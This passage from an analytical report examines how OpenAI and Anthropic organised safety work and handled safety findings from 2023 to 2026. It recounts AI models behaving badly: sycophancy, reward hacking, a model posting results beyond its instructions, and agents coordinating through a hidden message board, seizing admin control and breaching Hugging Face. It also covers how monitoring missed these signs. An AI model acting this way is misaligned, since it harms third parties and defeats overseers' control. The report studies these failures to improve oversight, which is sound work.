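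OpenAI then moved the remaining researchers into its wider research arm. Critics took this as more evidence that the company wasn't serious about safety. Two weeks later, The Information also saw reason for doubt, partly because the new structure seemed to give Sam Altman more direct power. But several AI safety experts told the same reporter that separating the team from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the start, because it can set the two groups against each other. Kendall made a similar complaint about intelligence analysts who keep their distance from the people they are supposed to help.

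The experts were arguing about where the researchers sat, while Leike was arguing about the company's priorities. Moving researchers next to the engineers could end a feud between two teams without giving the researchers more computing power. The reorganisation also removed a team whose leaders included a co-founder, who could presumably get a hearing from the chief executive more easily than an ordinary research manager. John Schulman, another co-founder and OpenAI's alignment lead, left for Anthropic that August.

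Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in April, told Fortune (2024) in August that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people across most kinds of work) were still there. He described people "individually giving up" rather than leaving together. His estimate depends heavily on whom he counted as working on AGI safety. If it is roughly right, departures may have changed the work more than the new structure did.

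### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. One reason he gave for leaving was that OpenAI limited what he could publish. Publishing can give analysts another way to raise a finding their managers don't act on, so who they report to matters more when publishing is limited.

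Part of the work of Brundage's team passed to Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, according to Fortune (2024), but Brundage did not say where the other staff would go. Economic research clearly belongs under a chief economist, but no single department is the obvious place to study whether the company as a whole is ready for its own models. That work could easily be dropped when a team breaks up.

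OpenAI had created Mission Alignment a month earlier, on 25 September 2024, to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and given its leader, Achiam, the title of chief futurist. He told colleagues in July that he was leaving.

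The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. That seems to overstate its role, since it had seven people and a brief to promote the company's mission, while Superalignment was a research programme with a claim to a fifth of the computing power. Counting every closure as the loss of the same kind of safety team also exaggerates the pattern. Neither small team seems to have had a fixed role in approving models, so closing them probably affected launches less directly than the changes at Preparedness did.

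When Rosie Campbell, another safety researcher, left OpenAI, PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* noted that those leaving in this wave often cited changes in company culture and too little investment in safety. Their agreement gives the complaints some weight, because they worked on different things and left at different times. But contented employees rarely resign in public, so the published complaints don't show how common the view was among those who stayed.

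### The merger of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, Maxwell Zeff of Wired reported that Heidecke was leaving after a reorganisation meant to integrate the safety and research teams. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had already led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under her. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a critical essay on Substack. A tester's finding sent by the ordinary route therefore passes through Jain, Glaese and Chen before it leaves the research organisation.

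In the memo, which PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) also quotes, Chen attributed the change to "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", because OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals. Chen also told Wired that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

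This argument is reasonable. A ten-day test fits easily into a 100-day release cycle but takes up a quarter of a 40-day one. If the testers can begin only after the training team has finished, they are likely to delay the launch or leave out some of the testing. A manager in charge of both groups can have the testers start on an early version of the model, and can settle a dispute over computing time the same afternoon instead of sending it up two management chains.

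According to The Next Web, critics answer that a safety team inside research has less structural independence and less leverage to delay or block a product. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* also treats the structure as more important than the number of safety leaders who have left.

Their worry and Chen's hope both arise because the merger put safety and research under one head. When separate heads disagree about a launch date, somebody above them both has to hear the disagreement. A shared head can settle it herself, which is faster, but the chief executive may never learn that anyone wanted a delay. This could happen even if Glaese is careful about safety, because settling such conflicts is a normal part of her job, and she would look like a poor manager if she referred all of them to her superiors.

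How much independence the safety teams lost depends on whom Heidecke reported to before the merger, which is unclear from public accounts. If he already reported to a research executive, the merger may have added a layer of management without reducing the teams' independence much. If he reported to Altman, it was a large demotion for the head of safety. The Next Web counts the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had moved its safety organisation into a structure under a research lead, so the work may already have moved partway in that direction.

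Glaese's background also makes the merger harder to judge. She worked on safety as head of alignment, so she may understand a worrying result better than a product executive would. But the criteria Chen uses to judge her performance matter more. If her review depends on launching models on time, she faces the same conflict as the head of research in the invented example. A target such as resolving serious findings before launch would instead give her a reason to delay a launch until they were resolved.

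Chen's statement doesn't make clear how much power the safety teams have, either. A "direct role" could mean the right to stop a launch, or only the right to attend the meeting where others decide. NASA's safety staff attended such meetings before the Columbia accident and went along with the analysis that everyone else accepted. OpenAI's staff can also reach the chief executive through the Safety Advisory Group, which doesn't depend on the research chain. But Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who chaired the group in 2025, also left the company in July.

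### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

Leadership of Preparedness changed at least twice before 2026. In July 2024, OpenAI moved the team's head, Mądry, to other work without announcing it. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role with any power. Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan ran the team day to day. By April 2025, Candela had stepped down to do hands-on work on healthcare, and OpenAI said that several teams now shared the preparedness work.

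In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. He was apparently its first head in about ten months. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted in July that the company still had a head of preparedness after the merger.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI reportedly called the change part of streamlining before its planned stock market listing, while Altman was asking employees to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

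OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget apologised for inaccurate information in an updated version of *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), and said it understood that Scandinaro's departure as head was the only change. In *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), The Next Web added the denial above its original article and admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. It also noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

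Both sides say that separate people lead the work on separate risks, and neither says that OpenAI stopped doing it. They disagree about whether the three leaders and their staff still form a team. An outsider can't tell which description is fairer without knowing whether these people share a budget, meet regularly or write their assessments together. OpenAI had also said in April 2025 that the work was spread over several teams, so either Scandinaro had brought the work back together or there was less to disband than the report implied.

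The original article in The Next Web went further and said the new leaders sit inside the teams that ship the product. This contradicts OpenAI's statement that they all report to the head of safety, unless the leaders have two bosses. The critics have better support for their claim that nobody now works full-time on preparedness as a whole. Jain oversees all three areas, but she also runs the rest of the safety teams, so she has less time for each.

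That could matter for risks that cross the boundaries between areas. If a model is good at both breaking into computers and improving AI software, the two leaders assessing those abilities separately might be less worried than one person who saw both results. Someone also has to decide which area gets scarce computing time in the week before a launch. The safety lead in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments had that kind of overview, though it helped on only one of the two programming jobs.

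There is also a good argument for dividing the work. As The Next Web acknowledges, a central risk team can become a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on". A cyber specialist who works every day with the people building cyber safeguards may get a weakness fixed without writing to anyone. OpenAI could get most of the benefits of both arrangements if it also kept one person responsible for the combined assessment. Jain may already be doing this, but OpenAI's short statement doesn't cover it.

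In the same statement, the spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", although the July memo had made her interim head of safety systems. OpenAI may have made the appointment permanent, or the spokesperson may have shortened the title. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported in October that OpenAI had since dismissed three safety researchers. No further reorganisation of the safety teams seems to have become public. That isn't very strong evidence that none happened, because journalists rather than OpenAI disclosed several of the earlier changes, sometimes weeks afterwards.

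The structure was also hard to follow from inside OpenAI. A former employee told Obsolete that they could "never really tell what we had promised" or who was working on it. Each reorganisation risks making this worse, because a new team leader may not know which commitments they have inherited.

### What can a before-and-after comparison show?

Comparing OpenAI's safety record before and after the July merger would not isolate the merger's effect, because the company was changing in other ways at the same time. Chen's memo gives faster training and shorter release cycles as reasons for the merger, so the pace of work changed along with the structure. The models were also becoming more capable. Within about a month, OpenAI lost its second-in-command, its former chief operating officer, its chief revenue officer and its head of ethics, as well as Heidecke and Achiam, while co-founder Greg Brockman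 took a larger role.

Suppose, as an invented example, that OpenAI released six models in the year before the merger and found serious problems in three of them after launch, then released twelve the following year and found serious problems in six. The number of models with serious problems has doubled, but the rate is still one in two. The merged organisation may have halved the danger if the newer models were capable enough to be twice as risky, or changed nothing if they were no riskier. If OpenAI also began to search harder for problems, some of the six might have gone unnoticed a year earlier. The figures alone can't show which explanation is right.

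As The Next Web points out, the order of events doesn't establish a connection between them. OpenAI dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July, just after news of the merger came out. Going by dates alone, the attack would count against the new structure, but the models and the test environment must have come largely from the old one. OpenAI's decision in August to hold back training over safety concerns would count in the new structure's favour, but OpenAI had not said who made that decision.

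The bank studies could partly avoid this problem because they covered dozens of banks. A comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic would cover only two companies, and Anthropic also changed its rules that year. OpenAI moved its safety teams under Glaese in one step. If it had moved one team under research and left another where it was for six months, it would have had at least a rough comparison.

A before-and-after comparison can still test narrower claims, such as Chen's claim about an earlier role for safety staff. For each release, OpenAI could record when safety staff first got access to the model, when it set the launch date, and which decisions were still open when the first safety results arrived. It would need to measure testers' time in days as well as a share of the release cycle. If the cycle falls from 100 days to 50 and testers still start 20 days before launch, their share doubles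 but they have no more time to work.

Such a record would also need to start well before July 2026. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days. A company spokesperson told Obsolete that this description was not "very fair". If testing time had already fallen that far, a small increase after the merger could look like a success even if testers still had much less time than in 2023.

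Even good records would not separate the effect of the merger from the effect of a new boss, because Heidecke left as the new reporting line came in. If testers become more candid over the next year, it may be because they trust Jain more than they trusted Heidecke, or because they like being closer to the research teams. OpenAI could ask them why, preferably through someone who has no say over their pay.

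## What happened to safety findings before particular training and release decisions?

A single decision is sometimes documented well enough to trace a safety finding from the person who noticed it to the people who could act on it, even though OpenAI's overall record can't be used to isolate the effect of one reorganisation. Eight such cases at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between 2023 and 2026 are public in some detail. The questions for each are what someone found, where that person worked, how long before the decision they found it, who decided, and what happened next. It is usually hardest to establish who decided, because companies tend to write "we" instead of naming the decision-maker.

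### Bard and the first GPT-4o

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, a few months after the success of ChatGPT. Two employees who reviewed the company's AI products believed that Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements and recommended against the launch. In April, The New York Times reported that the director of their group had edited their document, removing the recommendation and playing down the risks. The director told the newspaper that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. She also said the reviewers weren't supposed to advise on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment.

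The reviewers worked in a separate group from the team that built Bard. If the report is right, the finding was altered within the reviewers' own reporting line, so their separation from the product team didn't protect it. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates, so the objection may still have had some effect.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into a single week to meet the launch date, and that some employees felt pressured to hurry. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The newspaper didn't identify a particular danger that testers had found and executives had ignored. That makes the case hard to judge, because any test that needed more than a week would have produced no finding, and so there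 would be no overruled warning to discover later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year later, OpenAI updated the same model and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered users too much. This is the best documented of the eight cases. The company published an account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and reporters later interviewed many of the people involved.

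Before it updates ChatGPT, OpenAI runs automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Experienced model designers also talk to the new version, in what staff call "vibe checks". Safety tests, which can block a launch, checked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. A small number of users then try the new version in an A/B test, which compares their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one. Nothing in this process measured sycophancy, the tendency to please users with agreement and praise.

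The automated tests and the A/B test looked good, but some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and give a more specific account of the warning. It came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member told them that the new version was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a channel on the workplace messaging service Slack to discuss the sycophancy.

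OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. This and the account of the Slack discussion could both be true. The testers may have named the problem among themselves but reported something milder, which would be a clear case of dilution. Or the Slack discussion may have been about GPT-4o in general, since OpenAI acknowledges that staff had talked about its sycophancy for a while. Finding out would require comparing the Slack messages with what the people who approved the launch received.

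Model Behavior did well on two of the four properties of placement, information and timing. It had the model before the launch, and the people deciding knew of its doubts. But it could not block the update, and it had no number to weigh against the good scores. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, expresses some sympathy for OpenAI. Odd models are common during development and can be very hard to diagnose, and the newsletter estimates that there are something like hundreds of signals to check before a release. A company that stopped for every hunch would rarely release anything. Judging how unreasonable the decision was at the time would require knowing how often the same testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine.

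The good scores were also weaker evidence than they looked. The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B tests measured those same ratings, among other things, so the model would naturally do well on that part of the tests. OpenAI believes the new reward also helped weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the new version brought people back to ChatGPT more often, and that the rate of return had become an important measure by the time Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. Neither their account nor OpenAI's names the person who made the final decision.

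Other researchers at OpenAI were studying emotional reliance, and their work would have helped, but it was not yet part of the launch process. In autumn 2024, some of the company's safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This was a reason to doubt that more frequent use meant a better product, although it doesn't prove that heavy use harms people, because unhappy people may use ChatGPT more.

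Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, gave an even earlier warning. Around 2020, she tested how the company's language model responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She worried that people were confiding in Replika, a companion app built on the model. Colleagues argued about it in memos and on Slack, and OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

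OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was obvious that the model was too flattering, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day. That version dated from March and was also too flattering. Sam Altman conceded this when he complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

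OpenAI also promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. This would give a team like Model Behavior more formal authority. But commercial pressure on such decisions remained. In October 2025, Turley told employees that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users 5 per cent by the end of the year.

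### Three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview

A safety finding can be much easier to act on during training than at launch. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports, for example, that the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the model had learned these habits and changed the training tasks so that it wouldn't learn them again.

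If a copy of the model from three days earlier didn't have the problem, somebody noticed it within about three days of training. That was a big improvement on Claude Sonnet 3.7, where Anthropic detected reward hacking only late in training. The company then built tools to watch for such behaviour. It started with a few automated classifiers and later reviewed every training environment (a task and its scoring rules) before and during a run.

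The warning therefore probably came from people or software very close to the training. Anthropic doesn't identify the team that noticed, its reporting line or the person who ordered the rollback. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide on major risks, but a three-day rollback may have been routine enough for the training team to decide on its own. Anthropic gave staff the first early version of the model on 24 February, after an alignment review, but the exact date of the rollback isn't public, so it is unclear whether staff were already using the model by then.

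Anthropic's other checks on the same model worked less well. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on 7 April, the company acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. For instance, it had trained the model on some faulty environments that its advance checks had missed. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk at this model's level of capability, but that more capable models would require more rigour.

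One of the errors was to let the training process reward or penalise the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, put the share of affected training episodes at around 8 per cent. Redwood counted this as at least the second independent incident of its kind at Anthropic. The company's monitoring caught one problem within days, but the company also repeated an earlier mistake.

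By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the environments in production for roughly a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems. But in some cases the first person to review a correct warning from the automated monitors had dismissed it as a false alarm, and it went no further, so faulty environments stayed in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening its criteria for dismissing a warning.

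In the same month, Anthropic's security team started a company-wide effort that took priority over other work, including research where necessary. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. A team outside research can evidently redirect a great deal of work if management backs it. But the effort overlooked model evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, so the security team's authority did little to address the risk there. Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation during such evaluations, in three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July.

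### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI let some of its staff use an experimental model that could work alone for very long periods. The company had tested the model first, but in use it did things the tests hadn't caught. In one case, staff told it to post its results only to Slack, but it also submitted them to a public project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew access. It then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately.

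OpenAI disclosed the pause on 20 July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. Staff had regained limited access to the model several weeks before that, so the pause must have taken place earlier. OpenAI didn't report who noticed the failures or who ordered the pause.

The finding came too late to affect the decision to let staff use the model, but in time to affect wider use. This supports the argument for placing safety researchers close to the work, since daily use revealed problems that planned tests had missed. The finding could affect wider use only because the company had limited access at first. Even so, outsiders saw the results on GitHub before OpenAI took the submission down, and some built on them in their own entries. The exposure would have been harmful if the submission had been dangerous rather than a technique for training small models.

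The evidence for the new safeguards is rather thin and comes from OpenAI itself. The company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

While OpenAI was learning these lessons about one model, agents in its training runs and cybersecurity tests were also exceeding their limits. The July attack on Hugging Face raises the narrow placement question of whether anyone at OpenAI had a warning and, if so, whom it reached.

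OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, describes three warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another. The team also saw agents on the internet when they weren't supposed to have access. This was about 46 days before agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. The report doesn't name the team or mention whom it told.

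On 27 June, 14 days before the breach, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, a shared software service failed and another alarm followed. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and added restrictions, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

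On 5 and 6 July, when the evaluations were about to restart, the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", according to the report. By then, the team that saw the board in May had known about it for about 40 days, and the on-call responders had known for just over a week.

OpenAI staff caught parts of the breakout three times, but nobody put the parts together. A week before the report came out, The Next Web had written that the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it. That account was too harsh on OpenAI because it left out what staff had caught, and too generous because it left out their failure to connect it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

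OpenAI's report doesn't suggest that anyone hid a warning. A more ordinary explanation is that signs of an attack inside the test environment could look normal, because the evaluation asked models to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI also wrote that such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. A security responder might see a noisy test, while an alignment researcher might see agents in the same logs cooperating to get round a restriction. Placing either closer to the test would not have helped much unless they also talked to each other.

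The research model that caused most of the damage was never meant for release, so it would not have had a launch meeting, where a company normally asks whether anyone has concerns. The report doesn't make clear whether the model was a big enough advance to fall under the *Preparedness Framework* anyway.

Missing the May warning may also have made the model worse. Agents had the message board and unintended internet access during part of its training. Axios notes that in some cases OpenAI's models received rewards after using methods their trainers hadn't intended, which can reinforce the use of those methods. If the team that saw the message board in May had been able to stop the training runs, both the model and the test might have turned out differently.

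At the time, OpenAI mostly monitored its most advanced training runs and its staff's use of its models. It has since required monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, are given tools during reinforcement learning or evaluations. By OpenAI's own retrospective estimate, its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, far less warning than the 46 days that the internal team's observation could have given. The new system's advantage is that the people it pages are expected to pause the activity when in doubt.

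OpenAI also promised to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must join the response, and who may pause a test or approve its restart. Presumably this was unclear before. An independent check of the warnings would be useful, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7–13 July, which was after all three warnings.

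All three warnings also came before news of the merger of safety and research, so the failure to connect them happened mostly under the old structure.

### The August holds and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI acted much faster in August. On the 7th, it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios reported the slowdown the same day in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In the article, a White House official confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

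Right after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. Safety testers usually have to wait for machines behind the launch team, but OpenAI gave safety and alignment research priority as it moved work into more secure environments.

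The finding about Astra came from automated tests and from specialists who tried the model on well-protected software. They showed that it could find unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI hasn't named the specialists or the person who ordered the holds. Jakob Pachocki, the chief scientist, explained the holds to reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so research executives may have made the decision. OpenAI reported that the investigation of the attack and the resulting repairs went through its usual safety governance, which includes the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It didn't say whether either body recommended the pause.

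This is decent evidence that a company with its safety teams under research can slow down its own research. But OpenAI's models had just broken into another company. State attorneys general were asking OpenAI to preserve documents, and Alabama's office sent a subpoena later in August. OpenAI stressed that the new measures weren't simply a reaction to the attack. Even so, executives under this much scrutiny have more reason to listen to a tester's worry than they would in an ordinary week.

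OpenAI later relied on new tests to argue that Astra was safe enough to release. In one, it tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra in none. The difference is impressive, but as with the 50 clean runs in the invented example, how much a score of zero shows depends on the number of tests. The model might also notice differences between a simulation and real work.

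Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The safety teams had by then been part of the research organisation for more than two months. Critics had predicted that this merger would make it harder for the teams to delay a product, but in this case OpenAI shelved a launch because of a safety result.

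It is only one case, though, and much about it is unknown, including whether the testers worked for Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, whether anyone argued for releasing the model, and whether the board committee used its power to halt a release. Everyone had also been watching since July for problems with staying within scope, so a fault that nobody outside the company was worried about would better test whether the safety teams can still stop a launch.

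### Did analysts closer to the work warn earlier?

The table puts the cases side by side. "Not public" means that the company hasn't identified the person or team.

| Case | What someone found | Who found it | How early | Who decided | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, March 2023 | Inaccurate and dangerous statements | Reviewers in a separate group | Before launch | Google executives | Launch as a limited experiment |
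| GPT-4o, May 2024 | No specific danger reported | Safety testers | About a week for testing | Not public | Launch on schedule |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The model "felt" off | Model Behavior, a product-facing team | Before launch | Not public | Launch, then withdrawal within days |
| Mythos Preview, February 2026 | Reward hacking | Not public; probably close to training | Within about 3 days of training | Not public | Three days of training discarded |
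| Long-horizon model, first half of 2026 | Actions outside its instructions | Not public; seen in internal use | After staff had access, before wider use | Not public | Pause, new tests, limited return |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | An unnamed team, then security responders | 46, 14 and 6 days before the breach | On-call staff on 27 June; otherwise not public | Tests continued, then the breach |
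| August 2026 holds | Possible Critical cyber capability | Not public | Before release | Not public | Training paused, release delayed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Did not reliably stay within scope | Not public | Before the planned October release | Not public | Release shelved |

The eight cases in the table don't properly test whether people close to the work see problems sooner, though some seem to support that claim. Somebody caught the reward hacking in Mythos Preview within days, and staff who used the long-horizon model saw failures that the planned tests had missed. But in five of the cases, the company hasn't made clear where in the organisation the people who noticed the problem worked. A proper test would also need one analyst inside a team and another outside it to look for the same fault at the same time, and this didn't happen in any of the cases.

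Before the April 2025 ChatGPT update was released, Model Behavior, which worked directly with the product, noticed that something was wrong with this version. Researchers who studied emotional reliance had been examining the general danger for months, and Krueger had seen an early form of it five years before. People further from the product therefore recognized this kind of risk earlier, although Model Behavior was first to notice a problem in the model itself. If the researchers had turned what they knew into a test, Model Behavior might have had a measurement to compare with the A/B results. Such a test was possible, since Anthropic had developed one for sycophancy in 2022.

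An early warning didn't guarantee a good outcome, either. The longest warning in the table, 46 days, was still followed by the breach of another company, while a warning within about three days was enough for Anthropic to undo the damage. Whoever noticed the reward hacking at Anthropic could evidently get the training reversed. It is much less clear that the OpenAI team in May could stop anything, or knew who could.

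The failures in these cases seem to fall at different steps of the earlier illustrative sum. In May 2024, a week of testing left the testers less time to find problems. At Google, if the press report is right, the finding was weakened as it was passed up to management. OpenAI's decision-makers heard the testers' doubts about the April 2025 update and launched it anyway. Before the Hugging Face attack, several people saw part of the problem, but the responsible leaders didn't receive all of the information. Moving analysts closer to the models would help most with seeing the risk, and perhaps with reporting it, but it would have done little for the OpenAI testers, whose doubts executives had already heard.

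The two companies also stood to lose different things by acting. Anthropic lost three days of training, whereas OpenAI would have had to give up the version of ChatGPT its users liked best. But this difference can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI would probably have lost very little by stopping one evaluation on 27 June.

### Which cases become public

Outsiders mostly hear about a safety finding if ignoring it led to a visible failure or if the company wants credit for acting on it. If a company quietly overrules a finding and no obvious harm follows, outsiders are unlikely to hear about it. The table omits the two delays Zico Kolter mentioned in his testimony because so little about them is public.

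Companies also choose when to publish. Anthropic described the February rollback in detail on 31 August, about six months later. In that post, it suggested that its heavy investment in checking training environments may have prevented worse incidents. That may well be true, but it is a reason to expect the post to feature problems Anthropic caught more than those it missed. To its credit, Anthropic also reported that reviewers had dismissed correct warnings.

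Delayed disclosure can mislead people who compare companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic was insisting in mid-August that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks after its own incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called Anthropic the second leading lab to reveal such a pause. Anyone comparing the two companies on 19 August would have counted only OpenAI's pause, and would not have known about Anthropic's month-long freeze in April either.

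A hypothetical example shows how far the public record could be from the truth. Suppose analysts raise 100 serious objections over several years, and executives act on 40 and overrule 60. If companies publicise 20 of the 40, and reporters trace visible harm to 6 of the 60, the public record has 26 cases, and executives acted on the objection in 77 per cent of them. If companies publicise only 2 of the 40, the record has 8 cases, and the share falls to 25 per cent. The true share is 40 per cent in both scenarios, so without knowing what companies leave out, readers can't tell whether the record overstates or understates how often executives act on objections.

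Interviews can fill some of the gaps, because people will describe arguments that left no public record. The public knows about the Slack channel on sycophancy only because employees told reporters about it, and it doesn't appear in OpenAI's own account. But some of those employees spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, and people who are upset about a decision may be more willing to talk than people who thought it was fine.

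Investigations after a failure are biased because investigators look for warnings and usually find some. OpenAI traced the message board back to May because of what happened in July. Its staff may have seen dozens of other odd things that spring that led to no problems, and a team that stopped work for each one would have stopped very often. To judge whether the May observation justified a halt, OpenAI would have to count similar observations from the same months and check how many led to problems.

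## Does it matter whether safety staff take part in negotiations?

A developer can test a model thoroughly before release and still have little control over how a large customer uses it. The contract sets what the customer may do with the model, where it runs, whether the developer can observe its use, and how either side can end the agreement. Executives may agree to these terms before anyone has reviewed the version the customer will receive, so negotiators can decide safety questions that never come up in a release review.

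Contracts are also hard to reopen. By the time a safety team notices that a limit doesn't work, the customer may have built systems around the model, and the developer has revenue to lose. When the US defence department decided in March 2026 to drop Anthropic's model Claude, it was in a hurry but still gave its offices 180 days to remove the model.

A safety analyst who takes part in negotiations can tell the negotiators which limits the company could enforce. A ban on a particular use is much less effective if the developer can't see what the customer asks the model to do. An analyst may also notice loopholes in the wording. A lawyer might accept a ban on "autonomous" weapons, but someone who has watched the model fail would ask whether a weapon still counts as autonomous if a tired operator approves each target in two seconds.

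But an analyst who has spent three months on a deal will probably want it to go through, and may later be lenient about uses they helped to permit. Davis's rule for CIA analysts on loan to policy offices would help if it meant that whoever negotiated a contract didn't also sign its risk assessment. Secrecy is harder to deal with, because negotiations are confidential and defence work is often classified. An analyst who finds a weakness may be unable to discuss it with the colleagues who understand it best.

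### Anthropic's two exceptions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of a negotiation between an AI developer and a government. The defence department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new platform, the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

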